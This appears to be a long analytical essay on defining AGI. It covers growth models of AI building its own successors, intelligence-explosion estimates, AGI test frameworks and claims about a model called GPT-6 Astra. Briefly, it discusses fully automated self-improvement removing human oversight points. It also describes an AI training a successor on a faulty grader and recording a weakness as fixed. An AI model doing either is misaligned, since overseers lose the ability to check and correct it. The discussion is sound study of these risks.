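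In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Those agents were not ready to build successors, but they suggest how a narrow system that can might arise. If a laboratory turned enough of its research into checkable tasks, and outside experts kept supplying the practice tasks for other fields, an AI could take over the laboratory's research without becoming good at open-ended work.

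### People who cannot build AI

An AI could be as general as most people and, like them, be unable to train a frontier model. A laboratory whose AI fails the successor definition therefore can't conclude that AGI doesn't exist yet.

A defender could answer that people can learn. A bright eighteen-year-old might become a good AI researcher after ten years of study, but many people wouldn't, and even the best researcher doesn't build a frontier model alone. It would be fairer to compare a large group of people with a large number of copies of an AI. Humanity did produce AI researchers, and a million copies of an AI that learned as well as an ordinary person would presumably produce some too.

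Under that comparison, the link between general intelligence and building AI still holds, but it depends entirely on the ability to learn. A model that comes out of training already skilled at AI research could meet the successor definition without being very good at learning anything else.

### Whether the system could fill its own gaps

Supporters of the definition can reply that a system able to build successors need not stay narrow. If it is bad at judging short stories, it can find that weakness, gather training material and build a model that judges them well. After enough generations, no gaps would remain.

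An AI that has to build a successor to fill gaps in its abilities isn't general yet, just as a flying school that produces pilots isn't itself a pilot. How much this distinction matters depends on how long the AI takes to fill each gap. If it could fill any gap over a weekend, it would be general for most practical purposes, but not if each gap took ten years.

The PostTrainBench results support the reply only for gaps that a program can check. A model trained by an agent beat the official version at function calling but fell far behind it at creative writing.

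The reply assumes, to begin with, that the AI can get suitable data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own. The AI would therefore have to generate much of the data itself. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models stop improving, or get worse, when each generation trains naively on the output of the last. As a counterexample, they give DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by searching through possible moves and training on what the search found. However, the rules of these games determine who won, which gave AlphaZero a reliable signal to train on.

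Most work has no such rules, so the reply also assumes reliable feedback. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that present methods would make AI capable at every kind of intellectual task, even with unlimited computing power, because performance may level off on tasks where output can't be rated automatically. Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this the evaluation problem. Builders need feedback that covers every kind of ability and still works when the AI is better than the people checking it. Genewein and colleagues consider the problem unsolved and one of the more plausible reasons self-improvement might stall.

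Poor feedback can also hide a weakness. An AI that can't tell good stories from bad ones might train its successor on a faulty grader's scores, see those scores rise, and record the weakness as fixed.

Closing some gaps also requires physical experience. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions to learn. Developers must wait for those failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. More machines can shorten some of the wait. If a nursing robot needs 10,000 hours of practice, 100 robots can get it in 100 hours each. But if a mistake in treatment takes two years to show up, adding robots won't reveal it sooner.

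Genewein and colleagues also hypothesize that models trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They imagine a modern model whose training data contained only science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that the model could arrive at general relativity. The AI would have to find new concepts in raw observations and test them against the physical world, no faster than the experiments could run. Laboratories could test a small version of this hypothesis by withholding a concept from a model's training data.

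The gap-closing reply is therefore convincing for work that a computer can both simulate and grade, such as programming and mathematics. It is much weaker for literary judgement, physical trades, and advice whose quality becomes clear only years later. An AI that met the successor definition would probably soon outperform people at the first kind of work, but a judge would still need to test it on the rest.

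### The intelligence explosion as a growth model

Ord points out that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on repetition. The first AI builds a second, which builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. But each new AI also faces a harder job, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements.

A model from the economics of innovation sets these two effects against each other. Let *A* be the level of a laboratory's software, which includes its algorithms and training methods. One way to measure it is by how much AI work the laboratory gets from a fixed set of chips. Let *R* be research effort, the number of researchers at work, whether human or artificial. The percentage by which *A* grows each month is proportional to

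*Rᵃ* × *A⁻ᵇ*

The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the rate at which the same team can improve it.

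While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives a growth rate proportional to *Aᵃ* × *A⁻ᵇ*, or *Aᵃ⁻ᵇ*. Growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if *a* is smaller.

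Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If *a* − *b* is 0.2, that doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 10.4 months. If *a* − *b* is −0.2, the next doubling takes about 13.8 months.

| Months taken | *a* − *b* = 0.2 | *a* − *b* = 0 | *a* − *b* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
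| Third doubling | 9.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Sixth doubling | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| All six together | 52 | 72 | 105 |

In all three columns, AI does all the research and builds one successor after another, so each laboratory meets the successor definition. Only the laboratory in the left column has an intelligence explosion, though even the one in the right column improves its software 64-fold in under nine years.

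The table begins after AI has taken over AI research. That change could bring a jump in speed, because a laboratory could run far more AI researchers than it employs people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI agent produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert AI would need no more computing power than today's AI. The AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Since AI would probably take over gradually, much of this jump could come before the threshold.

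### How large the returns to research are

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = *a*/*b*, and growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. When research effort and software have both grown steadily, *r* is the number of times the software doubled for each doubling of effort. If a field's workforce doubled five times while its software doubled seven times, *r* is 1.4. Once AI does the research, each doubling of the software also doubles the workforce, which yields another 1.4 software doublings.

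Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three areas are also compatible with a slowdown.

To estimate how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gives *a* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

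An *a* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since economists generally assume that *a* is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With *a* at 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if *b* falls enough to keep the same ratio, but progress never speeds up if *b* stays at 1.01. The 23-month estimate is the more reasonable correction because past growth is better evidence about the ratio than about either exponent separately, though the dramatic result still depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

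The estimates of *r* have other weaknesses, which Chan and colleagues set out:

- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale, so returns could be lower on a fixed set of chips.
- The data measure how efficiently laboratories train models, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it runs them.
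- Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people who published papers in an area, and that number depends on where they drew the area's boundary.
- Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better harnesses, which would raise *r*. More capable AI might also make discoveries that no number of mediocre researchers could.

Tom Davidson has done much of the work on this question. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which summarizes a later paper on the size of the effect, gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These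 gains would come from software alone, so growth in computing power would add to them.

The two papers are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* acknowledges. The later paper adds two factors that are hard to estimate, the initial jump in speed and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

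Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They say self-improvement might stall fairly quickly, or the resources it needs might grow explosively. But they don't think the growing difficulty of research will be the main obstacle. By one well-known estimate, keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power and efficiency together grow about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after a little more than a year.

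Part of that growth comes from buying more and better chips, which the software-only model excludes. Genewein and colleagues put the gain from algorithms alone at about threefold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase would take about 2.6 years, which is still far quicker than training people. The workforce can therefore grow fast, but whether it would keep ahead of the rising difficulty of the research again depends on *r*.

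### Delays between generations

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, with each discovery immediately making the AI researchers better. In the left-hand column of the table, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many would fit into 93 months. Nobody expects software to improve that much, but a model can fit well for a while before it breaks down.

Ord argues that delay is one likely cause of the breakdown. A better training method does little for the AI researchers until someone has used it to train a model. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so growth can't become infinite in that period, however much each generation adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage gain per year keeps rising.

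In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. The explosion comes entirely from the shrinking time between doublings, since each generation only doubles the speed.

Real delays probably can't shrink like that. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, though improvements to post-training are quicker. Suppose each generation doubles the software and no generation can take less than three months. The laboratory in the left-hand column would reach that limit after ten doublings, nearly six years in. From then on its software would improve 16-fold a year, without further acceleration. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which progress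 starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, continues for a while at a much faster but steady rate, and finally levels off.

Even without further acceleration, progress could be fast enough to worry people. An AI that made research ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year.

Ord also shows why a laboratory's early results can't settle whether growth will explode, since that depends on returns and delays at levels of capability nobody has reached. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, growth would be faster than exponential but would not necessarily be heading for infinity. A first successor that arrived unusually quickly would be even weaker evidence. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, and a judge could use those figures to check whether successive generations are taking less time.

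In these models, *A* usually stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour available, which Ord calls a labour explosion. This wouldn't necessarily make AI more general, so a laboratory could end up with a billion copies of a system that still couldn't judge a short story.

### When gains reproduce themselves

The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a condition for acceleration that comes from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person, and AI progress amplifies itself if each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round. Suppose one step in capability could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next model after testing and training. The same step makes further progress 2% harder. Gains die away if the reproduction number is below 1, but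 here it is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5, so they build on each other.

The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability, and people may still be involved when a laboratory crosses it. A laboratory could therefore have a reproduction number above 1 before AI had taken over the work, or meet the successor definition while staying below 1. Several laboratories that are each below 1 could also exceed 1 together if advances at one help the others.

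To show how much the strength of the feedback could matter, the paper places AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on a scale of capability. It sets the pace so that, without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number always below 1, brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22. With the strongest feedback, AGI arrives in four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. These figures are not forecasts, because no one has directly measured the feedback's strength or how much gets through.

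Amplification also tends to end, because improvements become harder to find as a research approach nears its limits. The reproduction number then falls back below 1 until a new approach offers more room for improvement.

If none of the benefit were lost, the reproduction number would equal *r*. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 and 1.01, it stays above 1 only if at least 72% of the benefit remains, so moderate losses would be enough to prevent an explosion.

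### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects losses of this kind. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says an explosion requires that models produce better models in a closed loop, that each round of improvement is larger than the last, and that the loop does not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but thinks friction undermines all three assumptions, and expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

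Much of the friction comes from the research itself. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs and settings, never changed researchers' jobs, despite great hopes for it during Lambert's doctorate from 2017 to 2022.

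More agents may not help much either. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and can perhaps manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar to each other, so they tend to come up with the same solutions. People also decide who gets the computing power, and no company is likely to let AI use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised, though Lambert thinks this would slow progress only slightly.

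Some of these objections would lose their force if AI met the successor definition. Such an AI would think of the tasks itself, so the limit on how many agents one person can direct would no longer apply. Lambert expects AI managers to hit a similar limit, though it might be much higher. Similarity between agents, which means a low *a* in the growth model, is harder to overcome because it would persist even with no humans involved.

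Lambert also doubts that AI will produce the novel discoveries that new approaches require. AI has since gone well beyond tuning. Genewein and colleagues list among its achievements a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. That answers the claim that AI can only refine what people have found. It doesn't show that AI can balance dozens of competing aims in a large model, because a proof only has to be correct.

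The prediction of linear progress is hard to test because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. On Anthropic's capability index, steady progress already appears as a straight line, so the steeper slope that METR found counts against Lambert's expectation if AI caused it and it lasts.

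Lambert thinks this slower kind of progress could still produce AI that replaces most remote workers, which many people would call AGI. So even someone who rejects an intelligence explosion can expect AI with very broad abilities.

### Narayanan on laboratory milestones

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan nonetheless takes recursive self-improvement seriously and expects jobs to change radically.

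Two months later, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Narayanan responded that people were conflating delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, each of which can happen without the next.

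Software engineering is Narayanan's main precedent. In 2025 many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. Narayanan expects that in other fields, too, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down.

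Faster individual work may not make science faster, either. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and their ideas converge. Lambert makes a similar point about agents that resemble each other.

The precedent is good evidence about the stage laboratories have reached now, but it is less useful for predicting what happens after AI meets the successor definition, because engineers kept their jobs by doing what AI couldn't. A laboratory whose AI could do only the specified tasks would fail the removal test as soon as the researchers left, because nobody would do the work between those tasks. Narayanan makes a similar distinction, reading the highest level on Anthropic's chart, still at 0%, as full autonomy on individual tasks rather than AI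 building its own successor.

Narayanan's claim about employment holds up well even if progress accelerates. In the growth model with *a* − *b* at 0.2, the second doubling arrives only about seven weeks early. That would not put a nurse or a lawyer out of work the next day, and slow adoption would delay the effects further. But the claim is only about sudden change, so it doesn't rule out a steady acceleration that changes most jobs over the following decade, and that acceleration could start with a laboratory milestone.

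Narayanan also argues that self-improvement need not lead to superintelligence, because "the bottlenecks are external". This applies more to skills that AI can learn only from the outside world than to AI research, where an agent can often make a change and measure the result on the laboratory's own computers. Chips and training time still limit that research.

Narayanan does treat the closed loop as a special case for human control. People don't need to supervise every task if they stay involved at enough points in the process. Fully automated self-improvement could remove those points, and Narayanan considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. OpenAI took a similar position that September, saying fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

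## Checking against definitions based on tasks and mental abilities

An AI that can build its successor may still be bad at much of what people do. Task-based definitions cover that other work, and the ability to build another system counts only if AI research is among the tasks. Anyone can apply these definitions to a released model without seeing a laboratory's records.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's framework rates a system on two scales, one for how well it performs and one for how broad it is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, after comparing nine earlier definitions. They gave these examples:

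| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, at chess | none yet |
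| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, at predicting protein structures | none yet |

"Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a judge compares a system's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent in English. To reach a level as a general system, an AI must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks or be deployed. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it an Emerging AGI.

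"Levels of AGI" suggests that its Competent level best matches many older definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional. One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, while another means the 99th.

No one can yet use the framework to show that a system is AGI, because Morris and colleagues didn't choose the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. Showing that a system isn't AGI is easier, because it only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

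The breadth scale is also coarse. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered.

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included Morris proposed a way to do the testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties:

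- perception
- generation, which includes speech and movement as well as text
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

A system and a large sample of people would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system beat in each faculty, with no overall average. A system below the human median in even one faculty would have a significant weakness. One at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further.

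They published profiles only of imaginary systems. Good tests were scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas were public, so models might have trained on the answers. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that DeepMind was launching a hackathon to build more tests.

### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and scored AI out of 100. They took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of results on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a full score counts as AGI.

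| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

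The total rose by 30 points in two years, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. GPT-5 still couldn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next, still made up facts, and was no faster at simple tasks. Most of the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and mathematics had already reached its maximum score. So the total may not keep rising at the same pace, which would bring it to the full score in another three years.

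Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a form of amnesia, like a new employee who needs every instruction repeated each morning. A score of 90% isn't AGI by the strict definition, so the main danger is that people will read it as nearly AGI. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

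In August 2026, the website for the ten-ability definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra has no official score. Anyone could work out a score for Astra from the definition's list of tasks, but two graders might disagree because there is no fixed set of questions.

A different kind of average would make the amnesia visible. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses generalized means. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, the generalized mean with exponent *p* is

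((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, strong abilities make up less and less for weak ones.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| Perfect in nine abilities, zero in one | 90% | 81% | 0% |

The coherence measure combines results across a range of exponents and gives GPT-5 about 24%. It penalises a missing ability, but the penalty can be erratic. If the amnesiac system scored 1% on memory storage instead of zero, its mean for *p* close to 0 would jump from 0% to 63%, though nobody using the system would notice a difference. A judge learns more from the ten separate scores than from any formula for combining them.

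### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that, with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled even if it cannot reason in general. Suppose two systems play a new card game equally well, but the first needed ten million practice games and the second needed twenty. A skill test would give them the same score. Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent, because it would also learn the next game quickly.

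ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. The test measures efficiency by counting the actions the system takes.

To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among players who completed that level. Because this leaves out players who failed, the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a typical person's performance.

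An action count covers only what happens during the test. A system may need few actions because it learns quickly, or because its training included many similar games. Unpublished test games only partly solve this problem, since a developer can still train a model on games of the same general type.

The result also depends on which resource a judge counts. A system could learn with fewer actions than a person while using far more energy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of human players at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Nearly all of that paid for their time, and the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

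### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He also told an interviewer that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web (2026), Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Nvidia and Crusoe both had a commercial interest in the claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester reported.

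The most striking evidence for the claim was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long it thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
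| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two widely reported scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored above 96% with the adapter, even when its reasoning setting was "none". The same model could evidently work out the rules, so most of its failures in the standard harness probably happened because it lost track of its earlier work.

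ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of doing so.

Even so, Astra learned efficiently. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

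ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and "adaptive efficiency". He also said that there will likely never be a single test for AGI.

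The result would add little to the ten-ability score. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten. Full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and collected OpenAI's reported results on current benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

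The AGI Society had no test of Astra itself for two of the oldest proposals, so it pointed to evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers had proposed as part of general intelligence.

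The AGI Society also separated Astra's achievements from OpenAI's. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. Under a task-based definition, only Astra's share counts towards a claim about Astra, whereas both models would count under the successor definition, which covers all the AI that a laboratory uses.

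Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

There are only seven other tasks, so an AI can't reach eight without doing at least one of those last three. Almost no human could pass. Forrester complained that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and pointed out that Marcus had also helped write the ten-ability definition, which uses an educated adult as its standard. The complaint is fair if the list is meant as a minimum for AGI. But passing would still be good evidence of AGI, because a system that did eight of the ten tasks would be hard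 to dismiss as narrow.

Marcus had proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues exclude physical work, so a system without a robot body could fail the cooking task and still be a Competent AGI in their framework.

None of the three definitions supported the September announcements. Morris and colleagues' framework had no agreed set of tasks, Astra had no official ten-ability score, and ARC Prize refused to treat its own test as sufficient. Astra may still have reached the Competent level. It more clearly fell short of the successor definition, since OpenAI's staff still chose what to research and which results to pursue.

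### Tests that AI soon solves

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. At the start of May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, Astra nearly completed the test. By mid-November, the ARC Prize leaderboard showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. If AGI were defined by that score, AI would have gone from nowhere near AGI to reaching it within a summer.

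Low scores on a new test can also be misleading. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected every question that a leading AI model could already answer, so low scores were almost certain at first (University of Sydney, 2026). In early 2025 the best of three leading models scored 8%, and Astra later scored 57.2% with tools. Only part of that rise reflects real progress, because the way questions were selected lowered the starting score.

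The successor definition mostly avoids this problem. It doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, because each new model becomes the one that the next must beat. But judges still need to tell whether the new model is better, and they usually rely on benchmarks. If both models score 99%, the benchmarks can't show which is better, and METR has already warned that Anthropic's tests are nearing that point. ARC Prize is considering tests of recursive self-improvement for its next benchmarks, but these could also become too easy.

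### Arbitrary weights

In the ten-ability score, speed counts for as much as mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The score depends heavily on this choice. If a judge who cares most about academic ability gives knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning 20% each, and splits the remaining 20% equally among the other six abilities, GPT-5 scores 79%. If a judge instead gives 20% each to visual processing and the three kinds of memory, it scores 39%.

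*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) avoids weights by setting a minimum for each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory. A system has to meet every minimum, and only its worst result in each family counts, so strong results can't make up for weak ones. Someone still has to choose the families and the minimums.

The successor definition doesn't require weighting the builder's abilities, since a weakness matters only if it holds up the research. However, a judge must weight the successor's abilities to decide whether it is *better*. If a new model gains ten points in programming and loses ten in writing, a laboratory that sells coding agents would call it better, but a publisher wouldn't. A judge can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring the successor to be better at AI research and no worse at anything important, but must still decide which abilities are important.

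### Which people to compare with

Each of the definitions uses a different group of people:

- Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question.
- Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
- Hendrycks and colleagues use a "highly proficient" well-educated person.
- ARC Prize uses members of the public who completed the level.

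The same results can place an AI below average or above almost everyone, depending on whether it is compared with skilled adults or with all adults. Suppose 5% of adults can translate Portuguese into English. An AI that translates better than 40% of them is below the Competent level, because it hasn't reached the middle of the skilled group. But it also outperforms the 95% of adults who can't translate Portuguese at all, which puts it ahead of 97% of all adults.

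The successor definition has a similar weakness. It compares the AI with the laboratory's own researchers, who are few and unusually skilled. Suppose two laboratories license the same AI, which would make 40 units of progress a year working alone at either. If the researchers working alone could make 50 units at the first laboratory but only 30 at the second, the AI fails the removal test at the first and passes at the second. A judge can reduce the problem by also asking whether the AI could build a model better than the best one anywhere, because the answer doesn't depend on who works at a particular laboratory.

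### Dependence on the harness

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a difference like the one between Astra's two scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

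Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use. They admit the odd result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can look up dates on the internet. Human participants should at least have the same tools, but the people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline had neither scratch pads nor code interpreters.

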